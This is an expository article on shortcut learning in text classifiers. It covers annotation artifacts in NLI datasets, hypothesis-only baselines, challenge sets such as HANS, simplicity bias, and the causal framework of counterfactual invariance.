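# Counterfactual invariance and shortcut learning in natural language processing models

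## What is a shortcut in a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and websites use them to flag abusive comments. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect texts, attach the right label to each, and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels. Because the developers don't specify what makes a message spam, the classifier learns to use whatever features of the text tend to occur with the label, including some that have little to do with the property the developers cared about.

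A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that an analyst judges the prediction should not rest on. A *shortcut* is a decision rule built on a spurious cue. It works on data like the training data and fails when the cue's link to the label changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from across machine learning. In one, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan, for example from a metal token visible in the image. Some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so the rule worked on scans from those hospitals but not on scans from new ones.

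### Two tasks and three datasets

*Sentiment classification*, one of two tasks that recur in the research on text, means deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. For example, "the plot drags and the jokes fall flat" should be classified as negative. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the dataset now known as IMDb, after the film website that supplied its reviews. It has 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing. According to the release notes in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, reviews whose writers gave four stars or fewer out of ten are labelled negative, those with seven or more are labelled positive, and those in between are excluded.

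In *natural language inference* (NLI), a classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true.

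The dogs come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built from photo captions (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). About 2,500 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, saw the captions without the photos and wrote three sentences for each: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, balanced across the three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman used much the same method for MultiNLI, or MNLI (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). Its 433,000 pairs start from ten genres of English, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations.

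In both NLI datasets, workers were given a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it. A worker who must write a false sentence for caption after caption will look for a quick way to do it, such as adding "not". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called the patterns left by such habits *annotation artifacts*. Still, the protocol was not clearly a mistake. When Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, had workers label automatically assembled pairs instead of writing sentences, the resulting datasets were no better for training models.

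### Fitting a classifier

Write x for a text, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. A loss function ℓ turns each output into a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that f gives to the correct label, which is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. With n labelled examples, the fitting procedure looks for the f that makes the average penalty

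(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. The technical name is *empirical risk minimisation*; "error minimisation" will do. The formula contains texts, labels and nothing else. It has no term for why a feature goes along with a label, so a feature that lowers the average is worth using whatever its origin. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, put the difficulty bluntly: the standard statistical toolkit has no concept that separates a spurious association from any other kind.

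Modern text classifiers usually start from a network that has already been trained on general text. The standard example is BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the network on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia, a stage called *pretraining*. They selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of those, and trained the network mainly to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage really followed another. In the next stage, *fine-tuning*, they added an output layer for the task at hand and adjusted all the network's parameters on labelled examples. Starting from the pretrained network, they could reproduce any of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues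 (2019) repeated the pretraining with more carefully chosen settings and found that the same design could perform much better than the original BERT had.

Pretraining gives the classifier a much richer set of features, but fine-tuning still minimises average error on the labelled examples. If "not" correlates with the label "contradiction" in those examples, a classifier that uses "not" will have lower error than one that ignores it.

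### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Developers test a classifier on examples left out of its training, usually by shuffling one collection at random and setting part of it aside. This catches overfitting, where the classifier has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. It cannot catch a shortcut, because a random split puts the cue into both parts in the same proportion.

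Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy example, training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), fit the original pictures equally well, and no number of additional pictures from the same source would distinguish between them.

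The remedy is to test on *out-of-distribution data*, which comes from a different source or process than the training data. Shuffling the data makes this harder. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that mixing data from several sources discards the information about which patterns hold in every source and which hold only in some.

How the new data differs from the training data also matters. No film appears in both the training and test halves of IMDb, so a classifier gains nothing by memorising titles and actors' names. But it can still rely on a word that goes with bad reviews in both halves. MNLI goes further and keeps five of its ten genres out of the training data. However, workers wrote the hypotheses for those genres under the same kind of instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues found the same artifacts in them. So for this shortcut,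 testing on the unseen genres is still a same-source test, even though they look out-of-distribution.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set of film reviews, half negative and half positive, contains 25 reviews with the word "horror", 20 of them negative and 5 positive. These counts are invented, but Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror" was among the words associated with the negative label in simple classifiers trained on IMDb reviews.

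A classifier that ignores the word "horror", and knows nothing else about these reviews, has to give each label a probability of one half. It gets about half of them right, with an average penalty of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A classifier that gives "negative" a probability of 80% whenever it sees "horror" gets 20 of the 25 right, and its average penalty drops to 0.50. Training to minimise error therefore favours the second classifier. A test set from the same source will have roughly the same proportions, so the second classifier will score better there too.

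Now take the classifier to a website where the proportions are the other way round.

| Reviews containing "horror" | Negative | Positive | Accuracy of the word rule | Average penalty, word rule | Average penalty, 50–50 guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20 | 5 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| New website | 5 | 20 | 20% | 1.33 | 0.69 |

The rule now classifies 5 of the 25 reviews correctly, which is far worse than guessing. Its penalty is nearly double that of a classifier that never learned the word.

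Real classifiers combine evidence from many words, which makes the harm from a shortcut harder to see. Suppose the rest of a review contains mild praise that makes "positive" three times as likely as "negative", while "horror" multiplies the odds by four in favour of "negative" in the training data. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the label, the combined odds are 3 to 4, and the classifier answers "negative". That is the more likely label on the training source. On the new website, where "horror" favours "positive" by the same factor, the odds should be 12 to 1 for "positive". A rave review with odds of 10 to 1 from its other words would still be classified as positive on both sites. A classifier with a shortcut can therefore get the easy cases right and fail mainly where the other evidence is weak.

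Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this kind of reversal on three datasets of book reviews, news articles and film plots. They made a cue correlate with the label in training, then reversed the correlation at test time. On data like the training data, ordinary error minimisation beat a method designed to discard unstable cues by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. After the reversal, it lost to the same method in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete reversal is harsher than most changes a classifier will meet in use, so the 58.1-point gap is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The second method's smaller loss on familiar data also matters, because developers will see it first.

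### Confounding, selection and intervention

The word "horror" may go along with bad reviews because of *confounding*, an association between two variables produced by a common cause. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, suggest that fans of romantic comedies may give every film higher ratings than horror fans do. The reviewer then affects both the genre reviewed and the score, so the genre word predicts the score without influencing it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give a medical example in which a research centre trains a classifier to find a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write, including the boilerplate at the top of each note. The classifier puts weight on formatting,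 and its accuracy falls at hospitals outside its training data.

Another possibility is *selection*, where the association arises because entry into the dataset depends on both variables. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number, but among horror films only the excellent ones do. In this dataset, "horror" goes along with *high* scores, and the collector's threshold alone produces the link. Two accurate datasets about the same films could therefore lead a classifier to treat the word in opposite ways, which might explain a reversal like the one in the table.

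Annotation artifacts fit neither description very well. When a worker adds "not" because the task requires a false sentence, the label produces the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues treat label-generated cues as a separate mechanism for roughly this reason, whereas Kaushik and colleagues attribute spurious associations to confounding alone.

An *intervention* changes one thing and leaves alone everything that does not depend on it. The count shows that 80% of the training reviews with "horror" are negative, but not whether the genre itself affects the correct label. An intervention tests this by changing the film in one of those reviews to a comedy while keeping the reviewer's opinion the same. The correct label does not change, so if the classifier's answer does, the classifier is relying on the genre. Veitch and colleagues use an even smaller edit, from "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian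 food", which should not change the predicted sentiment.

By the same reasoning, a feature's link to the label can vary from source to source without the feature being spurious. Feder and colleagues note that "boring" may be a stronger sign of a bad review for books than for kitchen appliances. They do not count the word as spurious, because calling a book boring expresses dislike, and an edit that removes the word can remove the complaint.

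Interventions on text are harder to carry out than to describe. If the horror film had been a comedy, the review would also mention different actors and scenes, but swapping one word leaves those unchanged. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting American English into British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's country is assumed to have influenced the text's subject as well as its spelling.

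Three questions remain for any given classifier. The first is which cues it uses, which accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data cannot show. The second is which of those cues it should ignore. Veitch and colleagues leave this to the analyst and the application. A company that will only ever classify reviews from one website may be content to let "horror" count, but a company that plans to move to another website should not be. The third is how to test whether the classifier relies on a cue, since the ideal test needs a second version of each text that differs only in the cue and whatever follows from it, and nobody has written those versions.

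## What shows that models rely on surface cues?

Researchers have looked for shortcuts in text classifiers mainly in two ways. They hide part of the input to see how well a classifier performs without it, or they write new examples in which a suspected cue points to the wrong label. The best-known experiments of both kinds date from 2018 to 2020, and their scores are for models from that period.

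### Hiding part of the input

In NLI, the label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always chooses the most common label. On SNLI, always choosing that label is right for 34.3% of the test pairs. Gururangan and colleagues removed the premises and trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it got 67.0% right. On MNLI, it got 53.9% right in the genres it had trained on and 52.3% in unseen genres, while always choosing the most common label would have got about 35% right.

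To find the words responsible, they calculated the *pointwise mutual information* of each word and label:

log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

This measure is zero when a word and a label are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than expected by chance. Before it was calculated, 100 was added to every count to keep very rare words from topping the list.

Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and approximations such as "some" and "at least". Neutral ones had modifiers ("tall", "sad", "favorite") and reasons introduced by "because". Contradictions had "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", but also "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens, while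 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. The example in SNLI's instructions to workers contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"), so it may have given them some of these habits.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. In SNLI, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 91% of the hypotheses with "asleep" were contradictions. The network's largest relative gains over the most-common-label baseline were on SNLI and MNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. It did no better than that baseline on three of the five datasets where people mostly labelled ready-made pairs.

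Hypotheses can also carry information about the label when people did not write them. On one dataset that a program generated from older annotations, the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, well above the best published result for classifiers that saw both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues attributed part of this to world knowledge. "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" is likely to be false, whatever the premise. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that the hypothesis carries information about the label, but someone still has to look at the words to decide whether that information is an artifact.

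The same approach works for reading comprehension, where a system answers a question about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, left existing models unchanged and scrambled either the questions or the passages. Most of the datasets they used are fill-in-the-blank exercises.

| Dataset | Whole input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
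| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What (news), missing names | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN news, missing names | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD, answers copied from the passage | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

(The SQuAD figures measure word overlap with the correct answer. The first row comes from an older kind of model than the next three.)

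When the missing word was a verb, the model did better without the story than with it. On bAbI, which has 20 kinds of artificial puzzle, models that could not see the real question still scored above 50% on 14 of them. On one, the model scored 60% without the question and 39% with it, which suggests that the full model had hardly learned to use the question. Kaushik and Lipton pointed out that without these comparisons, nobody could tell whether a new model had become better at matching questions to passages or only at guessing from the passage.

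Partial-input models score low on SQuAD and CNN, but a low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of cues. Feng and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by planting an artificial cue in SNLI, with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Each label had three combinations of code words, and no single code word identified the label. A classifier that saw both sentences could determine the label perfectly from the code words, while one that saw only one sentence could not find the cue.

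Word overlap is a cue that can only be measured by comparing the premise with the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the labels are balanced, such a hypothesis is entailed about 96% of the time.

### A cue in the data and a cue in use

A hypothesis-only score measures how well the hypotheses in a dataset predict the labels on their own. A classifier that sees both sentences could use the same cues, but it might instead use the better evidence that the two sentences provide together.

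Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models rely on artifacts in the hypothesis by splitting each test set in two. They called an example "easy" if a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got it right, and "hard" otherwise. The best of three models that saw both premise and hypothesis got 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MNLI examples from genres seen in training, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on these artifacts.

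The hard examples are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a full-input model that scores 72.7% on them must be relying substantially on the premise. These examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording or a doubtful label. Artifacts probably explain some of the accuracy gap between easy and hard examples, but the split cannot show how much.

Changing the premise while keeping the hypothesis is a more direct test. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its original answer. Full-input models built on RoBERTa often changed their answers, even when the hypothesis contained a strong artifact.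 A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and datasets, but found that some full-input models did rely on one part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether AI judges, models that assess the work of other models, rely on surface cues. A successful partial-input test shows that a cue exists but not that the judge relies on it, so the study also moves a cue within a record, leaves the actual error in place, and checks whether the judge's answer moves with the cue.

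### Examples on which the cue gives the wrong answer

Before researchers had edits of this kind, they mostly tested for cues with challenge sets, which are collections of new examples that a model using the cue should get wrong. For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 errors that a leading model had made on MNLI. They attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap and 13% to negation words, then wrote programs to produce large tests for these and several other weaknesses.

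Some tests add a statement that is always true. If a premise entails "The country's history has been turbulent", it also entails "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". The addition sounds odd but doesn't change the correct label, and human annotators agreed with the original label on 91% of such pairs. All six models lost accuracy. The leading model fell from 74.2% on the MNLI genres it was trained on to 47.2% with "and true is true" and 39.5% with "and false is not true", compared with 33% for guessing.

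The second result probably reflects an overlap shortcut rather than a negation shortcut, even though the added words include "not". A model using a negation shortcut should call more pairs contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase when they counted the errors by type, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The models instead called more pairs neutral, probably because the extra words reduced the overlap between the sentences and the models treated low overlap as a sign of a neutral pair.

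Results from a test using antonyms are consistent with models relying on word overlap. The test replaces one word in a sentence with its opposite, so "I love the Cinderella story" is paired with "I hate the Cinderella story". The correct label is "contradiction", although the sentences share every other word. The best model labelled 36.4% of these pairs correctly in genres it had seen in training. On average, 86% of the models' errors came from choosing "entailment".

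Naik and colleagues also tried to remove this weakness through training. They added a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" attached and retrained two models. One, a fairly simple recurrent network, improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test. When they changed the added words to "green is not red", it scored 49.0%, because it had learned to disregard only the original phrase.

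*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests reliance on word overlap more precisely with a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS targets three rules that a model might pick up from MNLI. Each rule is a narrower version of the one before, so the training counts below overlap.

| Rule: the premise entails... | Example where the rule fails | MNLI training pairs for / against the rule | BERT's accuracy, entailed / not entailed |
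|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap:* any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% / 16% |
| *Subsequence:* any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% / 4% |
| *Constituent:* any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% / 16% |

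HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis fits one of the rules, but only half are entailed. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set, but it labeled nearly every HANS pair an entailment. Three older models did the same, with at most 11% accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for any rule. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got every pair wrong.

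HANS holds the cue constant and varies the correct label, so it can distinguish a model that consistently follows a rule from one that is generally confused, which would make mistakes on both labels. Crowdworkers found HANS difficult, with 76% accuracy, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists scored 97%.

The scores do not show why the models behave this way. BERT might not represent the grammar it needs, or it might represent it without having learned from MNLI that grammar matters to the label. McCoy and colleagues favoured the second explanation. The same version of BERT had done well in earlier tests of subject-verb agreement, which require distinguishing subjects from objects. They also retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, and its accuracy rose to roughly 100% across HANS. *Beyond Leaderboards*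 (2020), a survey of NLI diagnostics, lists such retraining as one way to distinguish a gap in the training data from a limit of the model.

BERT's improvement after additional training is weaker evidence that it had learned the grammar in general. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the additional training data, BERT handled some of them well. But it scored 0% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the first sentence entails the second. The remaining training data still included passive premises with non-entailed hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

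Researchers also disagree about how well HANS results apply to ordinary text. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found that a large RoBERTa model got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI.

### Balancing a cue

With some datasets, researchers can run a cleaner experiment by making the cue useless without inventing unfamiliar sentences. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this for a task in which a model must choose the missing assumption in an argument. In one example, the argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. The model has to choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which supports the argument, and "All other search engines redirect to Google",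 which undermines it.

BERT got 77% right in the best of 20 training runs, three points below people with no training in the task. This was suspicious, because the answers depend on knowledge that the text does not supply, and there were only 1,210 training examples. Niven and Kao found that in 64% of the examples, "not" appeared in only one of the two candidate assumptions, and that assumption was correct in 61% of those cases. Other common words were weaker cues.

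They then removed the claim and the reason, leaving BERT to choose between two assumptions. Its best run scored 71%. Adding back only the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding back only the claim raised it by two. They summed these gains to account for the six points missing relative to the full input, and concluded that cues explained BERT's whole performance. This is not very convincing, because the sum compares the best runs of separate experiments and the two gains may not add up.

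Their next experiment gives much stronger evidence. They copied each test example and negated its claim, so that the other assumption became the right one. Any rule that looks only at the two assumptions gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores exactly 50%, however many word cues it combines. BERT, trained without the negated claims, averaged 50% on this balanced test, and its best run reached 53%. This shows that BERT had actually been using the word cues in the data.

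Balancing deals only with the cues it targets, though. When Niven and Kao added negated claims to the training data as well, BERT scored above chance again. They attributed this to patterns linking words in the claims to words in the assumptions.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

BERT failed completely on this task and RoBERTa had mixed results on HANS, which raises the question of when a model with a good shortcut available will learn anything better. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) approached this question by asking why pretraining helps. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS as a whole. BERT scored 49.9% without pretraining and 62.5% with it, and the larger RoBERTa model scored 77.1%.

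One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model enough about language to handle sentences that contradict the shortcut, even if it has seen none in its labelled data. The other is that pretraining helps it learn from the few such sentences that it has seen. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in MNLI where all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise but the label is not entailment, about 0.2% of the training set. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261 contradicting cases, presumably because they matched the words more strictly.)

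To decide between the explanations, they removed more and more of the non-entailed training pairs, starting with those that had the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once 6.4% of the training data was gone, most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, as bad as models with no pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. This is good evidence for the second explanation, that the pretrained models needed counterexamples but could manage with surprisingly few.

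About 85% of the 727 counterexamples contradict only the lexical overlap rule, not either of the narrower rules. BERT did best on the lexical overlap part of HANS, with 75.8% accuracy against 52.7% on the subsequence part. BERT also took longer to learn the counterexamples. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary test score stops improving will therefore stop before the model has learned the counterexamples.

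A few hundred counterexamples in the training data are not always enough. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases among Quora questions, where two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. They then tested the models on PAWS, a challenge set where reordering the words often changes the meaning, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". The Quora data contains 247 counterexamples of this sort, but pretraining made little difference. BERT scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it, and no RoBERTa model passed 43%.

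The distinctions in PAWS are harder to learn than those in HANS. When the researchers trained the models directly on challenge examples, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS, which uses few templates, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples. Training BERT on related datasets alongside the Quora data raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain disappeared when the researchers removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, which suggests that the related datasets had mainly helped BERT learn from those counterexamples.

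### Why simple features come first

Models learn shortcuts early partly because most of the training data supports them. In MNLI, about eight examples support the lexical overlap rule for each one that contradicts it. Networks also seem to learn simple features more readily even when the data doesn't favour them, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*.

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training, they scrambled one kind of feature at a time. Scrambling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the complex ones had no effect. Networks trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph also used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone could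 get 95.4% right.

In these experiments, the preference did not reduce accuracy on familiar data, since the simple feature was sufficient. But according to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that some image models relied on a *less* predictive feature because it had a simpler, linear relation to the label.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network will move on from a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels as briefly as possible. The total length of a description is

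K + n × L

where K is the number of bits it takes to state the rule, n is the number of examples, and L is the average number of bits per example needed to encode the labels given the rule's predictions. A shortcut has a small K and a larger L. A more complex rule replaces it only when

n × (L_shortcut − L_complex) > K_complex − K_shortcut

As a made-up example, suppose that the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, that counterexamples make up 0.2% of the data, and that the shortcut uses 5 extra bits on each of them. The complex rule then saves an average of 0.01 bits per example, so it makes up for its extra length after 100,000 examples. If counterexamples are ten times rarer, this takes a million examples.

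This agrees with the removal experiment on MNLI, because without counterexamples the complex rule saves no bits and no amount of data will displace the shortcut. It also suggests that pretraining may shorten the description of the complex rule by supplying some of its parts. If the difference in the example were 100 bits instead of 1,000, 10,000 examples would be enough. Experiments on language models provide some support for this. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that two things predict how much a feature will influence a model: how easily the model can extract it after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains.

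More data is not always better, according to Kasetty and colleagues, because some unreliable cues are complex and a network with less data may never learn them.

The theory behind simplicity bias is still incomplete. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that the bias arises in small networks, even on some data that no straight line can divide into classes. It also suggests that training to a very low loss may strengthen the bias. This seems to conflict with the finding that BERT needed longer training to do well on HANS, although a pretrained network starts training from a very different point than the networks in the proof.

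It is also uncertain whether simplicity is the real cause. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how networks change during training, reviews evidence that networks learn averages before more complicated statistics, and that language models follow the frequencies of single words very early in training. But networks may just favour the most common patterns, which may tend to be simple in natural data.

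The order in which a model learns features can also be a poor guide to which ones it relies on after training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes image networks that learned colour before shape but classified by shape at the end of training.

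## What does counterfactual invariance require, and how much of it can be checked?

Challenge sets such as HANS each test for a few cues, which someone has to suspect in advance and write examples for. Veitch and colleagues set out a requirement that applies to any attribute an analyst thinks a classifier should ignore, and a partial check that needs only ordinary labelled texts. Most of the later argument has been about what the check proves.

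### The definition

Let f be a classifier, X a text, and Z an attribute that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of the film in a review. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z, with nothing else changed except what Z affects. The classifier is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with exceptions only of probability zero. In the hospital example from Feder and colleagues, Z is the hospital, and X(z) is the note that a physician at hospital z would have written about the same patient with the same diagnosis. An invariant classifier predicts the same diagnosis whichever hospital's version it is given.

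A classifier that gives every text the same label satisfies the definition, whatever Z is. Invariance alone therefore doesn't make a classifier good, and it should be used as a constraint alongside accuracy.

The definition applies to the predicted label, not the correct one, which sometimes does change with Z. Suppose a shop wants to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, without the prediction depending on whether the review is favourable. Veitch and colleagues point out that a very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful. If the same person had been less enthusiastic, the review might have earned fewer votes, but an invariant classifier would still have to make the same prediction, which only some shops would want.

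Each collected text exists in only one version, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of invariance that an analyst can measure without the other versions. These consequences depend on how the label and the text are causally related.

### Two causal graphs

In *causal prediction*, the text helps cause the label. Predicting a review's helpfulness votes is an example, since readers vote after reading the review. In *anti-causal prediction*, the label helps cause the text. Veitch and colleagues treat star ratings this way, reasoning that a reviewer writes the text to explain the score.

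A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A complete graph for a review would need nodes for topic, tone, writing quality and much else. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by dividing the text into three parts according to their causal links with Z and the label, Y. They use symbols for the parts, but plain names will do:

- The *unaffected part* does not depend on Z, though it may have a causal link to the label.
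- The *label-free part* may depend on Z but has no causal link to the label.
- The *shared part* depends on Z and also has a causal link to the label.

These parts are not separate passages of the text. In a review of a comedy, the word "hilarious" reflects both the genre and the writer's approval, so it belongs to the shared part. The topic of a product review might belong to the unaffected part if it influences helpfulness but does not depend on sentiment.

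| | Causal graph | Anti-causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Label (Y) | Helpfulness votes | Star rating |
| Attribute to ignore (Z) | Sentiment of the review | Genre of the film |
| Arrows from Z | To the label-free and shared parts | To the label-free and shared parts |
| Arrows between text and label | From the unaffected and shared parts to Y | From Y to the unaffected and shared parts |
| Link between Y and Z that is not causal | Confounding or selection | Confounding or selection |

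The last row describes the usual source of a shortcut. For example, books may get more favourable reviews than clothing, and people who buy books may be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. The type of product is then a common cause of sentiment and votes. A classifier trained on such data will learn to use traces of sentiment in the label-free part, even though those traces have no effect on the votes.

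Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z *purely spurious* if

Y ⊥ X | (unaffected part, Z)

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". For someone who already knows Z and the unaffected part, the rest of the text then contains no further information about the label. The enthusiastic reviewer breaks this condition, because enthusiasm affects length and length affects helpfulness. The condition would hold if sentiment changed only wording that readers don't care about.

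### Reading the signatures off the graphs

Veitch and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. Such a part always exists if Z is discrete, like genre, though it may have no content. Any independence between this part and Z must therefore also hold between an invariant classifier's output and Z. Measuring this *independence signature* requires only texts, labels and a record of Z, such as genre tags.

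An analyst can find these independences by tracing every path between two variables in the graph, ignoring which way the arrows point. Association passes along a chain (A → B → C) and through a common cause (A ← B → C) unless the analyst holds B fixed. A common effect (A → B ← C) blocks association unless the analyst holds fixed B or something that B causes. For example, genre and quality both affect how many reviews a film gets, so restricting a dataset to films with at least 100 reviews lets association pass between them.

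In the anti-causal graph, the only arrow touching the unaffected part comes from Y. Every path from there to Z must pass through Y, and the arrow leaving Y means that Y is never a common effect on such a path. Holding Y fixed therefore blocks them all, whether the link between Y and Z comes from confounding or selection. An invariant classifier must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

which is the *conditional* signature. Among reviews with the same rating, the classifier's outputs must have the same distribution for every genre.

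The causal graph with confounding but no selection gives a different answer. Here the arrow runs from the unaffected part into Y, and every path onward to Z leaves Y against another incoming arrow, either from the shared part or from the common cause. Y is a common effect on all these paths and blocks them as long as nobody holds it fixed. An invariant classifier must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z

which is the *marginal* signature. Its outputs must have the same distribution for favourable and unfavourable reviews overall.

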